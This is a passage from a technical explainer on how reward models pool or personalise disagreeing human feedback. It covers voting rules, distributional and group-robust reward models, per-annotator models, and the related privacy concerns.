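All three models were much less accurate on disputed posts, but this doesn't show that majority voting harmed them. Accuracy compares each prediction with a single label treated as correct. When the annotators split two to one, three different annotators might have produced the opposite label, so even an ideal model's predictions would often not match. Training on vote shares also made no significant difference to accuracy.

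The confidence figures are more informative. Majority labels leave out whether a post was disputed, and the model trained on them was more confident in its mistakes. Averaging outputs that disagree automatically lowers confidence, but lower confidence seems right here.

Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge several limits. With three annotators per post, it is hard to tell whether a lone dissenter had a different idea of hatefulness or misread the post. The study used one dataset and one small model. Averaging the annotators' outputs at the last step also pools them again, which may lose what the separate outputs had learned about minority views.

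*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) tested models on predicting people's ratings of text that sometimes attacked others for their race or religion. A model that saw only the text was off by 0.48 points for the average rating and 0.87 for an individual's rating. A pooled prediction can thus be fairly close to the group's average but much further from most members' ratings.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

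Averages and votes can also hide how much people care. Suppose two thirds of people prefer a terse answer by 1.5 units of utility and one third prefer a detailed one by 4. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks the terse answer with probability sigmoid(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and the second with probability sigmoid(−4) ≈ 0.02. In the pooled data, the terse answer wins

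2/3 × 0.82 + 1/3 × 0.02 ≈ 55% of the time.

A pooled reward model therefore scores the terse answer about 0.2 higher. But the mean difference in utility is

2/3 × 1.5 − 1/3 × 4 ≈ −0.33

so on average people are better off with the detailed answer.

The pooled model gets this wrong because people's choices reflect the strength of their preferences only up to a point. The minority already picks the detailed answer 98% of the time, so even if they preferred it by 40 units instead of 4, the terse answer would still win 54.5% of comparisons.

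Training can then turn a slight lead into nearly uniform answers. In the idealised solution, reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With β = 10, a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would give the terse one almost 90% of the time after training.

One could object that a unit of utility may not mean the same thing to everyone. Someone who picks the detailed answer 98% of the time may care deeply about detail, or may just be very consistent about something trivial. The example shows that pooling doesn't maximise average utility, but not whether developers should want to maximise it.

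### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to pooled feedback with "hidden context" ranks answers by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who the annotator was. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that people prefer it to each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward that the model can set freely for each answer.

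Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns to prefer answers that leave the grant out. Most users then have slightly less to read, but poorer students who don't hear about the grant may be unable to afford college.

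Pooling ranks answers by mean utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, in which case quirks average out. This ranking fails when some answers divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover mean utilities from anonymous comparisons. They don't treat the mean as the ideal in every case, because following it can mean catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which can be dangerous.

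Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what the theory of voting adds. Three versions of the bridge summary illustrate several of their points. Suppose editors rank them as follows:

- 60% prefer one sentence to two sentences, and two sentences to a full page.
- 40% prefer two sentences to a full page, and a full page to one sentence.

People prefer the one-sentence version to each of the other two by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 0.6. The two-sentence version wins only 40% of comparisons with the one-sentence version, but everyone prefers it to the full page, so its count is 0.7. A pooled reward model therefore ranks the two-sentence version first. The one-sentence version is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure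 to choose such a winner among the known faults of Borda count.

Some people would call this outcome a success, since two sentences are everyone's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count rewards broad acceptability. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The rule also lets near-duplicate answers change the winner, which is harder to defend. Suppose the model that drafts the candidates writes four nearly identical one-sentence summaries, and editors choose at random between any two of them. Each one-sentence version now has a count of 0.54 and the two-sentence version has 0.52, so the winner changes even though the editors' preferences have not. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers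 must be to be treated as duplicates.

Cleaning the data can change the result too. Many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority choice before fitting the reward model. This amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head comparisons they win. In the example with three summaries, it would pick the one-sentence version.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like one sentence best claimed to prefer a full page to two sentences, the two-sentence version's count would fall to 0.4 and their favourite would win.

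Real reward models use the same parameters to score all answers, which creates a further problem. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because fitting the other comparisons changes the shared parameters in ways that reverse the ranking of that pair. A reward model that could score each answer independently would never make this error.

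### Repairs that keep one model

A pooled model can at least signal that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and gives the probability that A beats B as

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a number to a probability in much the same way as the sigmoid. A large σ marks an answer that people judge very differently.

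They tested the idea on a dataset in which some annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in reward when they trained a model only on helpfulness comparisons, and 77% when they trained one only on harmlessness comparisons. When they trained on both, this fell to 53%, so the method had detected the mixture.

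The researchers then scored answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted rewards, which penalises an answer that some annotators would judge very badly. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. A cautious version, which predicted a probability for each of several reward levels, did so in 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, these annotators had followed two different sets of instructions, and differences in personal taste may be harder to detect.

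The method needs no information about the annotators, but comparisons alone don't determine the numbers it predicts. For example, doubling every μ and σ leaves all the predicted choices the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this with two rough quality labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent.

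Suppose the reward threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "excellent" is 1. If 84% of people rate an answer at least acceptable and 50% rate it excellent, the mean and standard deviation of its reward are both 1. If only 69% rate it at least acceptable but 50% still rate it excellent, the mean stays at 1 and the standard deviation rises to 2.

The method also trains on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, so it needs several votes per pair but not the voters' identities. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can use vote shares too, but it can represent a split only as a small difference in reward, just as it would if everyone were nearly indifferent. In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the quality labels from other reward models or from language models used as judges, so those models' biases may have affected the results.

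Other methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, do not use a reward model. Nash learning trains a language model to win as many comparisons as possible against its strongest possible rival. If each answer loses to some other answer, the trained model chooses at random among several answers. According to the theory that Halpern and colleagues survey, the method's worst-case loss of average utility is about as small as any method can achieve with one anonymous comparison per annotator.

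Anonymity limits all of these methods. An even split between two answers might mean that everyone is indifferent or that each half strongly prefers a different answer. One comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but under some assumptions two are, if the developer knows that both came from the same person.

### Helping the worst-off group

Some methods use annotators' identities to protect minority preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed how a pooled reward model fails minorities. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. When the groups were equal in size, the pooled model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing.

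The method sorts annotators into a chosen number of groups and fits a reward model to each. It assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The language model is then trained to raise the reward for whichever group is currently worst off.

In one test, a model was trained on pooled feedback from two groups, one ten times the size of the other. It beat the starting model 55.1% of the time by the larger group's standards and 45.1% by the smaller group's. The max-min model reached 57.5% and 60.0%, respectively. But GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results, and two clearly opposed groups of simulated people are probably much easier to sort than real annotators.

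The groups' wishes don't always conflict. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, so a short positive review could satisfy both. But an answer can't be both terse and detailed, so some people will not get what they want, and the result depends on what counts as zero reward.

Suppose each group gets zero reward from the answer it likes less. If the model gives the terse answer a share t of the time, the group that prefers it gets 1.5t on average and the other group gets 4(1 − t). The lower of these is highest when they are equal, at t ≈ 73%. If each group instead gets zero from the answer it prefers and a negative reward from the other, the groups lose 1.5(1 − t) and 4t on average, and the larger loss is smallest at t ≈ 27%. Comparisons show how much more a group likes one answer than the other, but not where its zero lies, so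 the developer has to choose the zero some other way.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of various sizes. The max-min method served a minority badly if that group supplied less than about 20% of the data, because a reward model fitted to so few comparisons is inaccurate. Their alternative learns features from everyone's feedback and learns only the weights on those features from each group. It raised win rates by up to 20%, but it requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. Sharing features this way also makes it possible to model individuals.

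The methods need different information about annotators:

| Method | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | Nothing about the annotators |
| Majority vote | Several votes on each item |
| Dawid-Skene | Who gave each label, with several annotators per item |
| Predicting a range of rewards | Nothing about the annotators |
| Range of rewards with quality labels | Vote shares, plus two rough labels for a sample of answers |
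| Nash learning | Nothing about the annotators |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Who made each comparison, and how many groups to look for |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Which group each annotator belongs to |

### Can anyone average two comments?

Scores of 4 and 8 average to 6, but the comments "cut this to one sentence" and "add the vote count and the councillors' reasons" can't be averaged. A model that tried to follow both might put all the details into one very long sentence.

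Critics may not contradict each other very often, though. In *When Reviews Disagree*, Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026) looked for incompatible judgements about the same issue in pairs of scientific peer reviews. Explicit contradictions were rare enough that the researchers first had a language model pick out likely cases. Even in the resulting 800 pairs, experts found a contradiction in only 352. Where critics' points don't conflict, a developer can keep them all.

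Pooling feedback without removing anything produces long lists. *Rubricon* (2026) tested this on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. Combining five drafts written by a language model raised the average correlation with human rubrics from 0.364 to 0.402, but the list grew from about 21 criteria to 103. Selectively adding and removing criteria gave a correlation of 0.428 with only 32 criteria. The drafts came from a model, so this doesn't show what would happen with feedback from rival critics.

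Contradictions are probably more common in matters of taste, especially when many critics judge the same work. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect of about 40% of the films in a set of reviews. When language models summarise such reviews, they tend to smooth over the disagreement and favour the majority. Some strong models did well in the researchers' tests, but others did much worse.

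They solve this by settling the disagreement before writing anything. A language model turns each review into verdicts on seven aspects, such as "pacing: negative". An algorithm then looks for the set of verdicts closest to all the reviews together, and a language model writes up the result. This made the output much more consistent across models.

The result also depends on the voting rule. Suppose two critics like a film's pacing and a third doesn't. If the rule minimizes the total number of disagreements, the merged verdict is positive and the third critic's view is lost. If it minimizes the largest disagreement with any one critic, positive and negative tie, and averaging them gives a mixed verdict. Either way, the merged verdict omits the critics' reasons, such as "the middle hour drags", which are much more useful to a film-maker than a negative mark for pacing.

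Another option is to vote on written criteria. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a paper on medical consultations, three experts vote to keep or delete each proposed criterion and suggest changes in their own words. A criterion is kept if at least two experts vote for it. The system then merges overlapping criteria and revises them based on the suggestions.

Unlike the RLBFF filter, this could keep a point that only one critic noticed. If Anna proposed "check dates against the article" as a criterion, Ben and Carla would only have to agree with it. The others would probably vote down "write one sentence" unless they shared Ben's taste. But the two who like confident endings might also approve "end on a confident note".

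*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works from comparisons instead of comments. A language model proposes principles that might explain people's choices, and an algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The method then tests how well the remaining principles predict the original choices and discards those that do badly. A principle that describes only a few annotators may fail this test because it mispredicts everyone else's choices. The grouping step can also lose one of two opposing principles, such as "be brief" and "be thorough", if it puts them together because both concern length.

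Some conflicts disappear when each criterion includes conditions for its use. Yoshida and colleagues derive rubrics of this kind from inline comments, with examples for each criterion. If two editors seem to disagree about length but are thinking of different stories, "One sentence for a road closure, a full paragraph for a budget" could satisfy both. It wouldn't help if they wanted different lengths for the same story. Yoshida and colleagues didn't test how their method handles critics who disagree, and all the comments on research proposals in their study came from one reviewer.

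## How can a model represent each feedback giver separately?

A pooled model predicts the choices of an average person, and *PEBS* (2026) points out that this person may not match any real annotator. A per-annotator model predicts each feedback giver's judgements separately. Most of the model is shared, because people who judge writing have a lot in common, and a small part is specific to each person.

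How much this helps depends on how much people differ. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a game in which a player tries to pick whichever of two answers a randomly chosen judge would choose. Suppose Ben would choose the short answer 90% of the time and Carla 20% of the time. Without knowing who will judge, the player should always pick the short answer and will be right 55% of the time. A player who learns the judge's name first can pick the short answer for Ben and the long one for Carla, and will be right 85% of the time. If Ben and Carla both chose the short answer 70% of the time, knowing the name wouldn't help.

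### A separate output for each annotator

The most obvious approach is to train one model per annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) compared this with two designs that share more of the model between annotators. The researchers used BERT and 27,665 social media posts, each labelled as hate speech or not by at least three of 18 annotators. The multi-label design was a single model with 18 outputs, one per annotator. The multi-task design shared its lower layers but gave each annotator a separate small final layer, or head. To predict the majority label for a post, the researchers took the most common of the 18 predicted labels.

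| Design | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One model, 18 outputs | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Shared layers, 18 heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The separate models did worst at predicting majority labels, probably because each learned from one annotator's labels and some annotators had few. The heads avoid this problem because everyone's labels train the layers they share. The heads scored about two points higher than the model trained on majority labels.

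The advantage mostly disappeared on a second dataset, in which 82 annotators had marked six emotions in Reddit posts. The heads beat the majority-label model on only two of the six. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training set, and the emotions were rare, so some heads had no positive examples. When Davani and colleagues kept only the other 53 annotators, the heads scored higher on four emotions, but the two models' scores still largely overlapped across repeated runs.

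The heads were more clearly useful for flagging doubtful cases. If a share p of the heads predict hate speech, the variance of their predictions is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. On the hate speech data, the variance averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was right and 0.170 when it was wrong.

One way to handle sparse data is to have similar annotators share an output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains one output per group. This method predicted labels better than both majority voting and a separate model for each annotator, and it took less compute to train. But an annotator with unusual tastes has to join a group that doesn't share them.

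*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) uses demographic groups instead. It assumes that each annotator's bias comes from a distribution that depends on their demographic attributes, which provides a starting guess for people with few labels. But Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely improve predictions for people who aren't in the training data, so grouping people by how they judge looks more promising.

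### A vector for each person

Heads suit a model that outputs labels. For a model that writes, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, stored a few vectors for each person and placed them in front of the prompt, as if they were ten extra tokens. In one version of the method, person i's vectors are

e_i = e_0 + o_i

Here e_0 is a generic part that everyone shares and o_i is a personal offset. The model represents a new annotator with e_0 alone. Training uses every comparison twice, once with the annotator's own vectors and once with the generic ones, so e_0 captures what people generally choose.

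The researchers first tested this on ten annotators from a Reddit summarisation dataset, whose real choices they replaced with simulated ones. In the simulation, seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. It wrote summaries with the generic vectors that were about as long as those of an ordinary model trained on the same comparisons.

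Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as a success, because the simulated annotators always preferred the shorter text and an empty one is as short as possible. But no real editor wants an empty summary. Ben may choose the shorter summary in every comparison because he has never seen one that was too short. A model can learn from his choices that he prefers shorter summaries, but not how short is too short for him.

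They also trained Llama 3 8B on PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's ratings. GPT-4o then role-played individual participants, using their profiles and past feedback, and judged 76 exchanges involving 20 people. Three versions of the personalised model won 62% to 66% of comparisons with an ordinary one, although both kinds of model had access to the participants' written profiles. These figures somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because a tie counted as a win for both sides. The sample was also small, and a version without the written profiles scored 51% on the same 20 people but 65% on a larger sample of 70.

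### Inferring a person from a few choices

Learning a stored vector requires further training for each new person. In Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, a second network, the encoder, does this work instead. It takes a few comparisons by one person and outputs a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that stands for the person's taste. The reward model then scores each answer given z. Training maximises

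how well the model predicts the person's choices − how far the distribution of z strays from a standard one

The second term discourages the encoder from memorising individuals. At deployment, a newcomer answers a few questions and nothing has to be retrained.

The researchers tested the method with GPT-2 on simulated users, who each chose between answers according to a single quality. With two users, one judging by helpfulness and the other by honesty, the pooled model was right 49.8% of the time and the new method 74.8%. With four users, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which put the pooled model at a disadvantage. On another simulated dataset about pets, where the users agreed on many pairs, the pooled model reached 94.9% and the new method 100%.

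Poddar and colleagues also found that inferred rewards can differ in scale from person to person. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so one person's inferred rewards might range over 50 units and another's over 5. A model trained to please both would then mostly learn to please the first. The researchers solved this by replacing an answer's reward with a one-voter Borda count, the average probability that this person would prefer it to other answers, which always lies between 0 and 1.

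### Common features, personal weights

The fourth design gives each person only a short list of numbers. Barreto and colleagues developed it at about the same time as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*. The reward that person a assigns to answer y to prompt x is

r_a(x, y) = w_a · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of the answer, and w_a is a list of weights, one per feature, that measure how much person a likes or dislikes each. The model computes the reward by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.

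In the first stage, the model learns φ and the weights of everyone in the training data together. The probability that person a prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w_a · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)))

Training adjusts φ and all the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model learns whichever features best explain the choices and how they differ from person to person, without anyone specifying those features in advance.

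In the second stage, a newcomer compares a few pairs of answers. The model keeps φ fixed and fits only the newcomer's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and can't get stuck in a poor local optimum.

Suppose training has produced two features, brevity and hedging, each of which is 1 if an answer has the quality and 0 if it doesn't. The average person has a weight of 0.5 on both. A new editor, Ella, compares eight pairs of summaries. Four pairs differ only in length, and she picks the short summary three times. The other four differ only in hedging, and she picks the hedged summary once.

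For the first four pairs, the features differ by (1, 0), so the formula reduces to sigmoid(w_brevity). The best fit makes this equal to 3/4, which gives w_brevity = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. By the same reasoning, sigmoid(w_hedging) = 1/4 and w_hedging ≈ −1.1. The model can now predict her choice in a kind of comparison she has never made, such as a short, blunt summary against a long, hedged one. The reward difference is 1.1 − (−1.1) = 2.2, so the model predicts she will pick the short, blunt one 90% of the time, while the average weights would predict 50%.

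### When eight choices aren't enough

Ella's weights could easily be wrong. There is a 62.5% chance that someone picking at random would split four choices three to one or four to zero. If she had picked the short summary all four times, the best-fitting weight would be infinite, which can lead a model to write empty summaries.

The standard remedy, which *PEBS* applies to reward models, is to pull each person's estimates towards the average, more strongly when there is less data. One way is to subtract a penalty of (w − 0.5)²/2 for each weight w from the log probability of the choices. With this penalty, choosing the short summary four times out of four gives a weight of 1.3 instead of infinity. Ella's actual weights shrink from 1.1 and −1.1 to about 0.77 and −0.25, and her predicted chance of picking the short, blunt summary falls from 90% to 73%. The penalty matters less as she makes more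 choices.

Developers might also want to know how noisy each person's choices are, so that they can trust some choices less. A common model gives each annotator one number for how reliably they pick the answer they prefer. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency also depends on the subject. In PluriHarms, it varied more between themes than between annotators, so one score per person would miss much of that variation.

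### How well does the model predict strangers?

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs. The model had to learn these features itself from some of these people's judgments of about 61,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then tested it on 500 other simulated people.

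After ten comparisons by a newcomer, the model predicted about 70% of that person's other choices. Two large models of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than guessing when given the same ten comparisons in their prompts. Accuracy rose with the number of people in the training data. It hardly fell when their tastes became more diverse, provided the model learned at least 32 features.

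In one comparison, the researchers refitted only the last layer of a pooled reward model to each newcomer. This did no better than the pooled model without refitting, apparently because the model's features didn't capture what people disagreed about. Developers therefore can't simply train a pooled model on anonymous data and personalise its last layer later.

None of these tests used real individuals, but the researchers also tried treating existing reward models as people, reasoning that each reflects some group's preferences. They trained on all but one of the reward models and predicted the preferences of the one left out. The method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, the researchers had removed pairs on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, and removing them favours personalisation.

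Bose and colleagues included real annotators. The table shows how accurately their method and a pooled model predicted the choices of people who weren't in the training data.

| Data | Training people | Comparisons per newcomer | Pooled model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
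| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per training person | 20 real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training person | 20 real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 real | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

In PersonalLLM, ten reward models scored each answer, and the simulated people were mixtures of those models. The gain shrank from seven points to three when the simulated people were made more alike. On the Reddit summaries, it fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the researchers used 150 comparisons per training person instead of 100. Most of this drop came from improvement in the pooled model, which suggests that part of its earlier deficit was due to too little data rather than differences in taste.

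The PRISM result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. After about four comparisons from each newcomer, the model predicted newcomers' choices as well as those of people it had been trained on, with 71.0% accuracy in both cases. Four choices seem too few to reveal enough about someone to add ten points over the pooled baseline. Giving every newcomer the average weights would help to explain the gain, because the model would then use a single linear score for everyone, as the baseline does. If it still beat the baseline, the gain would have little to do with the newcomers' tastes.

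Other personalised methods did badly with so little data. On PRISM, Poddar and colleagues' method reached 64.6% on the people it was trained on but 58.2% on newcomers, which was below the pooled model. Another method, which represents each person by an ideal answer and scores other answers by their distance from it, fell from 70.8% on training people to 59.0% on newcomers. Both seem to have overfitted to the people in the training data.

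### Newcomers unlike anyone in training

Personal weights can only recombine features that the model already has. If nobody in the training data cared about rhyme, the model probably didn't learn a feature for it, and without that feature no choice of weights can represent a newcomer's hatred of rhyme.

The method of Bose and colleagues is stricter still, because a person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. It therefore represents every newcomer as a blend of a few basic tastes. If the only features were brevity and hedging, the model couldn't represent Ella's dislike of hedging. It would need a third feature that rewards blunt answers, and it would learn that feature only if some people in the training data liked such answers. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), which uses personal reward models as a voting jury, drops these limits on the weights so that people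 can weigh the same feature in opposite directions.

### More people or more comparisons?

A developer with money for 10,000 comparisons could ask 100 people for 100 each or 10,000 people for one each. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that bears on this choice. It limits how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population, strangers included. With m people and n comparisons each, and with m large, the bound is proportional to

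√((W/n + B) / m)

W measures how much the model's error varies between comparisons by the same person, and B measures how much its average error varies between people. Collecting more comparisons per person reduces only the first term, while adding people reduces both.

Suppose W = 0.09 and B = 0.01, on a scale where the error on any comparison lies between 0 and 1.

| People | Comparisons each | √((W/n + B) / m) |
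|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0104 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0032 |

With 100 people, collecting unlimited comparisons from each person is barely better than collecting 100 from each, because the model still has no data on anyone else. The same 10,000 comparisons help much more when they come from more people, and the bound is lowest when each person gives one comparison.

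Following that advice literally would defeat the purpose. The bound measures how well the training error predicts the error on new people, but not how small either error is. One choice from each person isn't enough to estimate anyone's weights, so a model trained on such data has little chance of finding which features divide people. A sensible plan is to ask each person for enough comparisons to estimate their weights roughly, then use the rest of the budget for more people.

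A second bound compares personalised models with pooled ones. If everyone has the same preferences, a pooled model is the better choice, because allowing for personal differences can't improve the best possible model, and a personalised model's extra flexibility means it may need more data to do equally well.

### Features with names

The features in Ella's example had names, but learned features usually don't. A model could replace brevity and hedging with their sum and difference, adjust everyone's weights to match, and make exactly the same predictions. Training therefore doesn't push the model to separate brevity from hedging the way a person would.

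In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for features that people can understand. They represent the difference between two answers as a list of numbers, then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to reconstruct each list from a few active features (on average four out of 32). A language model then looks at pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if another language model can use it to predict the feature's values on new pairs.

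Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched many of the reasons annotators gave. In Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries, 60.4% of written explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones.

The same dataset has annotator identifiers, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each feature's weight varied between people. Their model assumes that annotator a's weight on feature j comes from a normal distribution with mean β_j and standard deviation τ_j. A large τ_j means that feature j is a matter of taste. The preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists had the highest value, 0.42, and the next highest was 0.22. Most annotators strongly preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

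The researchers then personalised that one feature. They fitted a common model to the less active half of the annotators. They gave each of the more active annotators a personal weight for paragraphs, pulled towards the common value. After 16 conversations per person, this improved predictions by up to 1.1% on AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When there were few conversations, choosing ones whose answers differed strongly in format helped.

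A gain this small isn't surprising when only one weight is personal. The researchers accept that less transparent methods may achieve more, but theirs gives developers control over what is personalized. A developer can let people have paragraphs instead of lists without also adapting answers to their politics.

### Names and privacy

All these methods require a record of which judgements came from the same person. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) argues that datasets should keep each annotator's labels partly because of methods like these. Barreto and colleagues need only an arbitrary number for each person, not a name, and Poddar and colleagues can work with a batch of comparisons from one sitting.

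Identifying feedback givers by arbitrary numbers doesn't guarantee their anonymity, especially if they write critiques. Chen and colleagues showed that a classifier can recognise people from what they write. A developer who had lost the identifiers might use such a classifier to recover them approximately, but someone might also use it to expose a critic.

The personal parameters are sensitive too. A weight on "brevity" is harmless, but Movva and colleagues found features in PRISM that concern abortion and partisan language, and someone's weights on those could reveal their politics. Barreto and colleagues note that the weights can be fitted locally while the developer trains the shared features centrally, so in principle a user's choices could stay on their device. This doesn't protect the people whose comparisons trained the shared features.

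### Learning a quirk in order to remove it

So far the personal parameters have served to give people what they like. They can also help a developer to ignore it. The idea is to split each judgement during training into a shared part and a personal part:

r_a(x, y) = r_0(x, y) + q_a(x, y)

If Ben's parameters account for his preference for short summaries, r_0 doesn't have to account for it. The developer deletes or averages the personal parts before deployment.

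*Who Said What* (2017) trained a network on medical images that several doctors had graded. The network learned to predict each doctor's label, and the researchers then averaged the predictions. They reasoned that the individual labels contain more information than their average. *Learning to Contextually Aggregate Multi-Source Supervision for Sequence Labeling* (2019) gave each annotator a table that converts the shared model's scores into that annotator's labels. Only that annotator's examples update the table, while everyone's examples train the shared model, which is meant to learn the consensus.

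The evidence that this improves the shared part is mixed. When Davani and colleagues combined the heads' predictions by vote, they gained two points on hate speech and nothing clear on emotions. Muhumuza and colleagues found that averaging the annotators' outputs helped on unanimous posts but hurt on disputed ones. All these tests measured agreement with the majority label, so they can't show whether removing personal tendencies brought a model closer to the truth or only closer to what most annotators said.

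A more certain benefit of averaging personal parameters is that it counts each person once, however much feedback they gave. Dan's taste for single sentences would carry no more weight than Anna's or Carla's tastes, although he wrote most of the critiques. Bose and colleagues achieve something similar during training by dividing each person's total loss by the number of comparisons they made.

Separating personal taste from shared standards works only if several people judge the same kinds of answer. If only Dan judges the council stories, his taste will still look like a convention of the genre.

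Shared biases remain in r_0. When Li and colleagues used the generic vectors, the model still wrote long summaries, because seven of the ten annotators preferred them. Ferrara and colleagues give the shared bias its own parameter, which lets a developer remove that bias too and speeds up learning. With m equally active annotators and plain gradient descent, one step moves the shared parameter m times further than it would move the average of m independent ones. If the bias parameters are learned too slowly, the bias may end up in the reward instead. The developer still needs outside evidence, or an assumption, about how large the shared bias is.

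### Removing a critic's habits

The experiments above used labels, scores or comparisons, but the same design could be applied to critiques. In feedback modelling, where the model learns to predict the critique, each critic a could have a personal vector. The loss would become

−log π(f | x, y, a)

Dan's vector could then account for "Sharpen it up!", and the developer would use a generic vector whenever the model criticised its own drafts.

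This might not remove the phrase completely. A language model predicts a critique one token at a time, and the first words may reveal who is writing. If only Dan writes "One sentence is enough", a model that has just produced those words could continue with "Sharpen it up!" without his vector. Training partly with generic vectors, as Li and colleagues do, would encourage this, since the model would then have to infer the critic from the text.

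A more serious problem is that personal parameters absorb anything distinctive about a critic, including what the critic does well. Anna and Dan check dates. If Ben and Carla never do, a critic averaged over the four would catch a wrong date only about half the time. Averaging would weaken the date-checking the model learned from Anna and Dan along with their mannerisms. To keep the date-checking and drop the sign-off, someone has to decide which of a critic's habits make the summaries better.

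## What happens when a model learns from one person's comments on purpose?

If the person who comments on an answer will also read the next one, a preference such as Ben's for single sentences is worth learning, as long as the model uses it only for Ben. The personal reward models in the last section can estimate such a preference from comparisons, but in a written comment a person can state it directly and show what to change.

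Two systems from 2026 train on comments like these. In both, a language model plays the part of the person commenting.

### Critiques on the user's behalf

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) replaces numerical rewards with written critiques. A score of 0.4 shows that an answer fell short but not how to improve it, so a model trained on scores alone has to find out by trial and error.

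Each question in their data comes with the asker's earlier posts and a narrative, in which the asker explains what they want to know. A list of about five points drawn from the narrative serves as the marking scheme. Training repeats these steps three times:

1. The answering model reads the question and ten of the asker's earlier posts, then writes an answer.
2. A feedback model reads all of this plus the narrative and writes 16 different critiques.
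3. The answering model revises its answer once for each critique. A third model marks the revisions, and the feedback model trains on the critique that led to the best one.
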